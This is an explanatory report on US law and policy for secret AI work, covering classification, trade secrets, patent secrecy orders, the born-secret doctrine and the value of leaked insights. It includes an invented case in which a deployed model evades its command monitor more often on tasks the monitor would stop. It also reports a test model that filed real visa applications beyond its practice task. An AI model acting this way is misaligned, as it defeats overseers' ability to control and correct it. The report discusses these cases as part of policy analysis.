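# Punishing leaks of secret AI work: laws, sanctions and their effect on insiders who report concerns

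## What makes AI information secret, and the ways it gets out

AI work can be secret because a government has classified it, because a company holds it as a trade secret, or because an employee has signed a confidentiality agreement. Each kind of secrecy has its own penalties. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement may lose their job, while a person who passes military secrets to a foreign state may, in the most serious cases, go to prison for life. The same penalties can apply to people who disclose a secret because they believe it hides a danger, and much of the dispute over punishing AI leaks is about these people.

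Most of the people at risk are insiders, meaning employees, contractors or officials with authorised access to an organisation's secret information. An outside hacker may take the same files but never accepted a duty to keep them secret.

### Three sources of secrecy

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret because its disclosure could damage national security. In the United States, President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 set three levels according to the harm an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Only officials with delegated authority may classify something for the first time, but everyone who uses the material afterwards must carry the marking forward, so an engineer who copies a Secret paragraph into a test report must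 mark the report Secret.

The order covers information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it, so most research inside private AI companies starts outside the classification system. (Nuclear information is an exception. US law treats it as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, and calls it Restricted Data.) The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. An insider who suspects this has happened can challenge the marking through an official procedure, but must treat the information as classified in the meantime.

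To read classified material, a person needs a security clearance, which is a government's decision that it can trust them with classified information up to a given level. In the United States, this decision follows a background investigation, and the holder also signs a nondisclosure agreement. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the information their task requires, a condition called "need to know". For the most sensitive programmes, agencies also use compartmentation, which means they divide the work so that each person knows only what their own task requires, and keep a list of who has access to each compartment. This limits how much any one person can give away, whether deliberately or carelessly. It also means that an insider who sees something alarming often cannot tell whether somebody in another compartment already knows.

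A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It needs no government designation. For an AI company, the obvious example is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored in a file that a person with the right access can copy. Algorithmic insights, meaning techniques or design knowledge that improve AI systems, are harder to contain because an engineer can pass them on in conversation or remember them at the next job. Trade-secret protection can also end without any wrongdoing, since a rival who works out the same technique independently is free to use it.

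Contracts can cover the widest range of information. A confidentiality agreement can apply to internal discussions, unflattering test results or a delayed safety review, whether or not the information has commercial value or interests a government. It binds only the people who signed it, and the employer enforces it mainly through dismissal or a civil claim.

In practice, these protections overlap. Suppose a company installs its model on a military network. The weights remain the company's trade secret, the questions officers ask the model may be classified, and the technician who maintains the installation has signed agreements with both the employer and the government. A single log file can contain all three kinds of secret.

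### Leaks, espionage, theft and whistleblowing

People commonly use "leak" for almost any escape of information. Four narrower terms distinguish cases by who receives the information, why the insider discloses it and whether anyone with authority allowed it.

| Act | Recipient | Motive | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | The press or the public | Any, from conscience to office rivalry | None |
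| Espionage | A foreign power or someone working for it | To benefit that power | None |
| Trade-secret theft | Usually a competitor, a new employer or the insider's own start-up | Usually commercial gain | None from the owner |
| Whistleblowing | Someone who might act on the information, such as a manager, regulator, legislator or journalist | To expose suspected wrongdoing or danger | Present in some cases, absent in others |

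Whistleblowing, in the last row, is harder to classify because the term describes a disclosure's content and purpose, so it can be lawful or unlawful. It is most clearly lawful when the insider uses an authorised channel, meaning a recipient the law allows insiders to report to, such as an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or a congressional intelligence committee. An insider who tells a newspaper the same thing is still whistleblowing, but is also leaking.

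An invented case shows how the terms overlap. A researcher at a private AI company copies the unclassified weights of an unreleased model and gives them to a start-up in return for shares. A foreign ministry secretly finances the start-up. The researcher has broken a contract and stolen a trade secret. Whether the act is also espionage depends on what the researcher knew about the ministry's funding, because the term requires an aim of benefiting a foreign power.

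In the other case, a contractor gives a journalist a Secret evaluation which found that a model for sorting battlefield images keeps labelling ambulances as military trucks. This is a leak because the document went to a journalist, and whistleblowing because the contractor wants the army to stop using the model. If the evaluation also describes how the company built the model, the contractor has disclosed a trade secret as well. Giving the same document to an inspector general with the right clearance would have been whistleblowing but not a leak.

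People who disclose secrets seldom state their motives. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a story from the New York Times, relied on current and former officials who described a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced computer chips for the intelligence agencies. Those officials may have wanted to alert Congress to a shortage, help the request along or embarrass someone. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, declined to discuss the shortfall and complained that deliberations had been "leaked to reporters".

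Secrets also get out by accident. Former intelligence officials warned in the same story that staff who lacked computing power on secret networks might use unclassified ones for some problems and so expose classified information. This kind of accident, usually called a spill, can end a career, but it fits none of the four terms in the table.

### How much AI work is classified

Anthropic's model Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon Web Services. The two companies ran the secure software and the cloud that hosted the model, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026, Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, while OpenAI, Google and xAI had models only on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). By then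 the Pentagon was threatening to stop working with Anthropic, which was resisting its demand for authority to use the company's technology for "any lawful use".

The group of companies involved grew in May 2026, when the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI products on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* specifies networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is the Pentagon's label for cloud systems that hold information up to Secret, and Level 7 is commonly understood to mean systems above that. The department also reported that 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, but that figure doesn't show how many people use AI for classified work.

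Anthropic was missing from the list because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain threat, but it remained involved in secret work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to keep using an advanced Anthropic model, and that the two sides were finalising a classified contract. Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, citing the classified nature of the work. Later, The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which draws on reporting by Politico, described a joint NSA and US Cyber Command task force that will assess how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems.

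President Trump turned this practice into policy with a directive known as NSPM-11, which the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates to 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. He called for a plan for AI computing facilities with "high security requirements", and for partnerships in which agencies would help willing companies protect their technology, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Government screening could therefore reach AI company staff who never handle classified documents. He also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by early September.

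Nearly everything above is classified *use* of commercial models. A company trains a model in the ordinary way, under trade-secret protection, and delivers a copy to a closed network. The government then keeps secret the data given to the model, the questions and answers, and the purpose. In classified *development*, the government, or a company on its behalf, would train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) as a secret project, and the weights, the methods and perhaps the model's existence would be classified from the start.

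No government appears to have acknowledged a project of that kind as of early December 2026. The closest public example is a Pentagon plan described in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays MIT Technology Review. The Pentagon has discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports. The training would take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The plan would still adapt an existing commercial model. It would also create a new way for secrets to get out, because the model might repeat intelligence from its training data to a user who had no need to know.

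A government could classify an entire AI programme, so official silence is weak evidence that none exists. NSPM-11 lets agencies develop AI internally where security or mission limits make a commercial product unsuitable, and its annex is secret. But in May 2026 the CIA, the NSA and other agencies had too few chips on their classified clouds even to test the newest versions of ChatGPT. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one, so a hidden training run on those networks looks unlikely at that time, though it could have taken place elsewhere.

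### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump appointed Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI, or "super intelligence" as the administration now calls it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

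This body is a policy group, although its name and the intelligence chief in charge might suggest the secret development project that no government has acknowledged. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reported that the group will not function as a research laboratory. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarised the group's charter from the Wall Street Journal. The group is to review AI risks and the existing ways of reporting hacks and breaches to the government, and to recommend improvements under powers that agencies already have.

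The Force adopted the charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this started a 120-day clock. The Force's recommendations should therefore be due around 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. They also assigned Michael to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and similar problems.

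Their first case came from Anthropic. Between May and August 2026, a model being tested on a practice copy of a government form found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the company itself reported this to the government, and that the Force responded by telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately. The day after the first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton cited the visa episode as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

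The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news item, reports that the Force is urging agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents, but no official document seems to confirm this. The most recent account, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that after talks with US officials, AI companies committed to setting up internal monitoring teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026. It adds that, according to the White House, the companies wanted an independent oversight committee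 to meet by 31 January 2027.

In all of these arrangements, the company reports to the government. The public descriptions do not mention employees whose company does not report.

### An engineer with a concern

An invented engineer is in that position. She holds a Top Secret clearance and works for an AI company that supplies a model to a US agency under contract. The model runs on a classified network and carries out long tasks by itself, while monitoring software is meant to record each command. She compares the records with the state of the machines and finds files that no recorded command could have produced. Further tests convince her that the model has been running some commands through a route the monitor does not cover, and that it does so more often on tasks where the monitor would have stopped it. She tells her managers, who already know and are working on a fix but have not told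 the agency.

The agency would want to know about the fault, because Trump required in NSPM-11 that AI systems for national security be controllable, meaning that it is possible to monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. He also directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. One undisclosed fault would hardly count as repeated violation, but the risk of losing a contract gives the company's managers a commercial reason to repair the model before they disclose the fault.

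Her evidence includes every kind of secret. The records come from a classified network and contain details of the agency's tasks. Explaining how the model gets round the monitor would reveal parts of its design, which the company guards as a trade secret. Her employment contract requires her to keep the conversation with her managers confidential. She could write a summary that leaves out the agency's tasks, but she has no authority to declare it unclassified.

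She may also be wrong about something she cannot check. A senior official in another compartment may have received a full briefing on the fault and agreed to let the work continue. If so, her managers may not be free to tell her.

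## When a company's AI research can become a state secret

A company's AI research usually starts out as a trade secret. In the United States, the government can turn some of it into a state secret by classifying it under a presidential order, by attaching secrecy duties to a contract, or by blocking a patent. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons data secret from the start, without any government decision. The Espionage Act separately protects national defense information, which may include company documents that no official has marked.

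### Executive Order 13526

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe the damage that its disclosure could cause. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security".

The main obstacle to classifying private AI research is the order's requirement that the government own, produce or control the information. Suppose a company uses its own money to develop a training method that halves the cost of a frontier model. US officials could not classify the method just because foreign armies might badly want it. They would first have to acquire it, for example by buying the rights, or otherwise gain control of it.

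Officials can more easily classify the government's own tests of a private model. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026, directs several departments to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities. A company could therefore own an unclassified model while the government's measurements of it are secret. A cleared employee who learned the results could not share them with uncleared colleagues working on the same model.

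President Obama's order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", and if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified. These rules should protect a paper on why neural networks learn general patterns from being classified, but might not protect one on finding flaws in military software.

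But officials decide what counts as "clearly related". If an agency rejects an insider's challenge to a marking, the insider can appeal to an interagency panel, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

### Secrecy in government contracts

A contract can meet the ownership requirement because the company then produces information for the government. Agencies write classification guides that list which parts of a subject people must treat as secret. When a contractor's engineers produce something a guide covers, they must mark it as classified themselves, and no official needs to make a new decision.

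Research also produces results that no guide anticipated. If a contractor's engineer believes such a result needs classification, the order requires the engineer to protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A contract can also restrict unclassified results, for instance by requiring the agency's approval before the company publishes them.

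More companies may soon work under such terms. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the administration's push for the Energy Department's national laboratories to collaborate with frontier AI companies. Those laboratories are central to the US nuclear deterrent.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government impose secrecy on an invention it neither owns nor paid for, once someone applies for a patent. If the head of an interested agency thinks that publishing the invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the US patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (USPTO, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists (2016), a research group that tracks government secrecy, explains that the office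 then withholds the patent and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order.

An order lasts one year, but the government can renew it each year. The mildest type allows wide use of the invention and blocks only disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export. Another type treats the contents as classified, and a general order covers the remaining cases. An inventor may ask the patent office to lift or change an order, but the office sends the request to a defence agency, which decides. The office expects about five requests a year to lift an order.

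New secrecy orders rose from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 356 in 2024, when 6,471 were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. None of the 356 were "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors without government support, compared with 25 the year before. The figures do not show how many orders concern AI, and the Federation reported that, as of 2018, the government had not released its criteria for choosing which inventions to keep secret.

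John Doe orders may be unconstitutional because they are prior restraints, or government bans on speech before it is published. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) raised this possibility but knew of no inventor who had tested it in court. AI companies can avoid an order more easily by not applying for a patent. A company that wants to keep a training method secret from rivals has little reason to apply anyway, since a patent normally requires publication.

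### The born-secret rule and The Progressive

Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes anything the government has declassified. Obama's order left this category to the Atomic Energy Act, so the order's limits do not apply. In *‘Born Classified’* (1979), the media lawyer James Goodale wrote that under this theory the government had to prove only that the information met the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act requires. It did not have to prove that an official had classified the information or that anyone had leaked it.

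Goodale was writing about a case involving The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin. In February 1979 its managing editor sent the Energy Department an article called "The H-Bomb Secret" and asked it to verify the technical details. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had put the article together from interviews and public material, according to Zhang and Henderson in *AI “Born Secret”?*. Officials concluded that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

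In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the government accepted that some of Morland's facts were public. But it argued that a compilation of public facts could still reveal a secret, and that the article explained concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government with a sworn statement that the public literature did not contain the design described in the article. The defendants replied that any diligent person could find the material and that other countries already had it or could get it.

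On 26 March, Judge Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily banned publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom but could be corrected by a later court, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

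Warren also had to address the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. He pointed out that those documents were historical and that Congress had passed a specific law against the disclosure in his case, which it had not done in the earlier one.

In June the defendants asked Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the ban. The government had mistakenly declassified two reports on hydrogen bombs, which then sat on open shelves in the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three of the concepts in dispute. Warren still refused, ruling that an accidental declassification did not put the reports in the public domain and that recent press articles on the subject were too speculative to matter.

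The case also gives limited support to the government's compilation argument. Warren explained in this second ruling that one of the three concepts had never appeared in the public literature when he imposed the ban. He therefore did not have to decide whether facts that were all public could become Restricted Data when combined.

No higher court settled the question. Another newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter with the sources for the bomb's design, and the government dropped the case (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in one word on 1 October 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine ran the article that November (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*). The editors of The Progressive believed that the government gave up because they would have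 won on appeal. Parker regards Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, but Mark and Scher note that it does not bind other courts.

### Could an AI model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson, of Princeton, argue that the born-secret rule could apply to AI models. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons data regardless of who produces it. A student who works out a bomb design alone has created Restricted Data, so a company whose model produces one may have done the same. Zhang and Henderson also take from the Progressive case the premise that a new synthesis of public facts can count as Restricted Data. If the model then gives a user instructions for a nuclear bomb, the company may have communicated Restricted Data.

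Zhang and Henderson argue that whether the weights would be secret depends on how the company releases the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can filter what users see, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer filter reliably. They suggest that if the public can retrieve nuclear design information from the weights, the weights may have been "born secret" at the moment training encoded that information.

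The Act also applies only to a person who intends to injure the United States or has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure it or to benefit a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think Warren inferred such knowledge from the danger of the article itself. They think a court could do the same with an AI company, especially one that had publicly warned about such risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024. If a court accepted every step of this argument, the Attorney General could obtain an injunction against an imminent release, and people who disclosed the data could face prison.

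The argument is weakest where it cites the Progressive case to show that public facts can become secret when combined, because Warren found that the article contained something missing from the public record. A model that merely repeats textbooks is therefore a poor comparison, though one that fills the gaps between them by reasoning comes closer to what Morland did. The claim about the company's knowledge is also doubtful, because a general warning that future models may be dangerous does not show that the company knew what a particular model contained.

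Any injunction would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Under the Pentagon Papers ruling, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the text a model generates as the user's speech. They expect less protection for weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to express ideas to one another. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a company from publishing weights than ban particular answers.

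Uncleared staff at an AI company cannot compare their model's answers with secret designs, so they may not know whether an answer is right. Officials cannot tell them without confirming the secret. No one can reliably locate the part of a model's weights that holds a given fact, either. If the weights counted as Restricted Data from the moment of training, every engineer with access to them would be holding state secrets, possibly without knowing it.

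Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and set up a testing process that smaller developers can use too. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They recall that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in 1976 to show that the government needed to guard plutonium more carefully.

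### National defense information in company files

The Federation of American Scientists' *Not All Leaks of Classified Information Violate the Law* explains that no US law makes every disclosure of classified information a crime. The Espionage Act provisions that prosecutors use in most leak cases protect information relating to the national defense, and do not contain the word "classified". Courts have added that the US government must have held the information closely. In practice, this has nearly always meant classified government information.

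A federal appeals court departed from this in 2011, in the case of Dongfan "Greg" Chung, an engineer convicted of economic espionage for China. The court approved the use of a sentencing guideline for "gathering national defense information", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info*. Chung's papers concerned a space vehicle, a rocket, a fighter aircraft and a military helicopter, but none were classified or held by the government. His lawyer, John Cline, warned that the same reasoning could extend the Espionage Act itself to people who disclose unclassified company material. The court refused to rehear the case.

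Suppose an AI company's internal report shows that an unreleased model can find flaws in fighter aircraft software. The company funded the report itself, no official has seen it, and an employee gives it to a journalist. If the Espionage Act covers only information that the government has closely held, it does not apply to this leak. On the reading Cline feared, it could apply, because the report is secret and concerns the national defense.

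The ruling is still weak support for such a prosecution. It concerned the length of a sentence for a man convicted under a different law, and the judges relied on his intention to help China. It also appears to be the only ruling of its kind. A lawyer advising the employee could reasonably call an Espionage Act charge unlikely, but could not rule it out.

### Three test cases

The table applies the main routes to a training method and to a model that can design weapons.

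| Case | Executive Order 13526 | Invention Secrecy Act | Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method invented with private money | No, unless the government acquires or controls it | Only if the company applies for a patent | No |
| The same method developed under a defence contract | Yes, if it meets the order's other conditions | Only if someone applies for a patent | No |
| A private model that reconstructs weapon designs from public sources | No, unless the government acquires or controls it | Only if the company applies for a patent | Possibly for nuclear weapons, but not for chemical or biological ones |

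Even without classifying a company's technology, the government can use export controls to limit who may receive it. In 2026 the Commerce Department used these powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that cites a reportedly leaked copy of the notice. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company responded by withdrawing the models from all users.

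If the company invented the method before it signed the defence contract, the government can classify how a military system uses the method, but it has a weaker claim to the method itself. If the same engineers improve the method during the contract, they may struggle to tell which version belongs to the company and which to the government. An engineer who then moves to a commercial project could take her knowledge of a classified improvement with her.

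If the weapons model produced a design for a nuclear bomb, the design might be secret immediately. A recipe for a nerve agent would not be, even if far more people could follow it. Obama's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts when the combination reveals something new, but only if the government owns or controls the compilation, so a private company's model falls outside that rule too.

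### Proposals to restrict AI research on the nuclear pattern

Some authors want Congress to close these gaps by treating AI more like nuclear technology. De La Bruyère (2025) offers the Atomic Energy Act as a model for AI regulation because the Act let a private nuclear industry grow under federal oversight. Her argument depends more on the Act's licensing system than on its secrecy rules.

Mark and Scher examine copying the nuclear secrecy rules directly for AI. Agencies could then classify kinds of AI research even when private companies did the work, and a researcher who published classified work would face consequences similar to those for disclosing other classified information. Mark and Scher call this a sound policy in principle, although they don't say it should come first. They reason that new algorithms matter to AI as nuclear science mattered to the bomb.

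They also cite an early success for secrecy. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold their results. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists tested graphite too, but got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of.

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty that goes further. It aims to stop certain AI research, whereas a classification scheme would let that research continue in secret. Under *Article VIII*, an international body would label research as either controlled or banned. The restricted subjects include better ways to train frontier models, more efficient AI chips and any approach to AI other than machine learning. Governments would have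 to monitor controlled research and prevent banned research, and they could not help anyone teach or publish banned research.

Mark and Scher themselves raise the main legal objection. Marking a document secret does not by itself stop a publisher from printing it, as the Pentagon Papers showed, so the government would have to ask a court for an injunction. In the Progressive case, the government could cite the destruction hydrogen bombs had already caused. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had no comparable demonstration, and that courts had no clear precedent for banning speech because of a speculative risk. They also expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms more than model weights, because engineers write, discuss and teach algorithms. A secrecy scheme aimed at research would therefore restrict the more strongly protected of the two.

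Congress would also have to pass a new law, and Mark and Scher doubt that ordinary rule-making could keep up with the field. Officials would struggle to identify what was secret, because the same change to a training method may improve both a medical model and a cyberweapon, whereas a table of bomb measurements is easy to recognise. AI researchers work in many countries and often move between competing companies, while nuclear research depended on rare materials and a few large sites. Even if a foreign laboratory published the same idea a month later, American researchers would still be unable to discuss their own version in public.

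## What different leaks cost, and what they reveal

The damage from an AI leak depends on what gets out and who receives it. A rival who copies a model's weights can start using the model at once. A rival who reads about a safety failure may gain almost nothing, while a regulator who reads the same account might prevent an accident. An employer can dismiss someone for either kind of leak.

### Five kinds of information

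| Information | What a rival gains | What overseers and the public gain | Can the owner undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working model without the cost of developing it | Little, unless independent testers examine the model for dangers | No, but the copy loses value as newer models appear |
| Algorithmic insights | Better or cheaper models, often for several generations | Usually little, unless the technique itself creates a danger | No, but the advantage ends once others find the technique |
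| Capability test results | Clues to a competitor's progress and plans | Early warning that a model can do something dangerous | No, but the results go out of date |
| Safety incidents | Possibly a way round a safeguard | Knowledge of what went wrong and how often | Partly, if the company can repair the fault |
| The existence or purpose of a project | A reason to start or speed up a similar project | A chance to debate the project and its cost | No |

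Capability results are useful to both the public and competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that test scores for the models a company uses in-house can show outsiders a sudden jump in ability. But details of how the company divides its computing power could expose its research strategy, and competitors who learned that it had moved much of that power to internal research might speed up their own. Companies already publish some test results. Anthropic released detailed results for its Mythos model before launch, showing a large jump in cyber capabilities, so an earlier leak of the same scores would probably have done it little harm.

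An insider can often warn about a safety incident without disclosing everything in the full record. In the engineer's case, the agency could act on knowing only that some commands escaped the monitor, while an attacker would want to know exactly how they did. Charnock and colleagues similarly distinguish a company's general methods for shaping a model's behaviour, which it can usually describe safely, from the specific safeguards that catch violations. They suggest publishing summaries and giving regulators the details through secure channels.

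Outsiders who see the details can find faults the company has missed. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. If an insider had leaked the same findings to a newspaper, attackers could have read them before Anthropic fixed anything. Even without a leak, the government should learn of some incidents, because California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

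News of a project can help a rival and the public at the same time. The officials who described the secret $9 billion request for chips told Americans about a large spending plan, but they also told foreign governments that US intelligence agencies were short of computing power. No summary could have told the public about the plan while hiding the shortage, because the shortage was the reason for the request.

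### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, and most employees never need a copy. But an algorithmic insight may exist in code, design documents, messages, slides and several people's memories at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a company can reduce the number of these places but probably cannot eliminate them.

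Many insights are also small. Experts consulted by RAND said the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Even the most valuable insights can therefore be hard to protect. More people usually need to know them too, because engineers cannot apply a technique they do not know about.

Outsiders can infer parts of a model's design without a leak, from its answers, its speed or its published test results. For example, they could see that some new models reasoned at length before answering, and then try to build models that did the same. A company that accuses a former employee of passing on a technique would have to rule out the possibility that outsiders worked it out themselves.

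Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, adding six to an earlier RAND list of ways to steal model weights. The six include learning from former employees, drawing information out of staff in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts who took part worried most about human contact, including employees accidentally giving something away at a conference. These are judgements about what is feasible, not counts of actual leaks, so they do not show which route is most common.

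An insight can also be worth more than a single model, because a thief can use a stolen training method to improve every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before publication would not have had a model to run immediately or train further, as they would with stolen weights, but could have made each later model more useful.

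That person would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading US models on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly through better algorithms. DeepSeek reported that one final training run cost $5.6 million, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited in the RAND report estimated that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A small start-up with the same techniques could not have repeated the work, though it might have sold the techniques to someone who could.

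### How many months is a secret worth?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to measure the damage from particular thefts, but one can estimate it roughly from how quickly AI developers reduce the computing power needed to reach the same performance.

Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year. An insight that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of three then gives a rival about 12 months of ordinary progress. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same insight is worth about seven months. The general formula is

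months = 12 × ln(*s*) / ln(*g*)

where *s* is the saving from the insight and *g* is the yearly improvement in efficiency. Each secret is worth less time in a faster-moving field, because ordinary research would produce the same saving sooner.

The yearly improvement is hard to measure. The RAND report uses a threefold rate, based on language models developed between 2012 and 2023, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Its calculation depends on how much extra computing power improves a model, and there was enough data to estimate this for only three model families, all from Meta.

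Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. The threefold insight is worth about 14 months at his central rate, and from six and a half months to more than two and a half years across his range. He gives half the weight to an estimate based on falling prices for running models, which is closest to what he wants to measure but covers few models over a short period.

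Individual insights also differ widely from these averages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured progress, at the scale of models trained in 2023, to replacing an older design with the transformer. (The percentage is on a logarithmic scale, so that successive improvements add up.) Most individual tricks must therefore have contributed far less. Gains also depend on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put a decade's efficiency gain at 22,000-fold, but for very small runs the gain may have been only 20-fold. A stolen technique could therefore help a government with large data centres much more than a start-up with a few machines.

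The 12-month figure is an upper bound if the rival would eventually make the same discovery. If its own researchers would have found the technique four months after the leak, the leak lets the rival reach any given level of performance at most four months sooner. The benefit may be smaller still if the rival already has another technique that does the same job.

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, offers a clue to how long a rival would have taken, which nobody can observe. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists several measurements of this gap. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at three months. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For cyber capabilities, it found a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. *How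 far behind are open models?*, by the developers of a private test called WeirdML, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring the four-month figure closer to eight.

This makes 12 months look too high for many secrets, but the evidence is indirect. The gap measures how well models perform rather than who knows which technique. Developers of open models might catch up by using a different method, training on a closed model's answers, or obtaining leaked secrets. Some secrets may last for years because nobody else is close to finding them. The formula covers only savings in computing power, so it cannot measure in months an insight that gives models an entirely new ability.

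### What the atomic spies achieved

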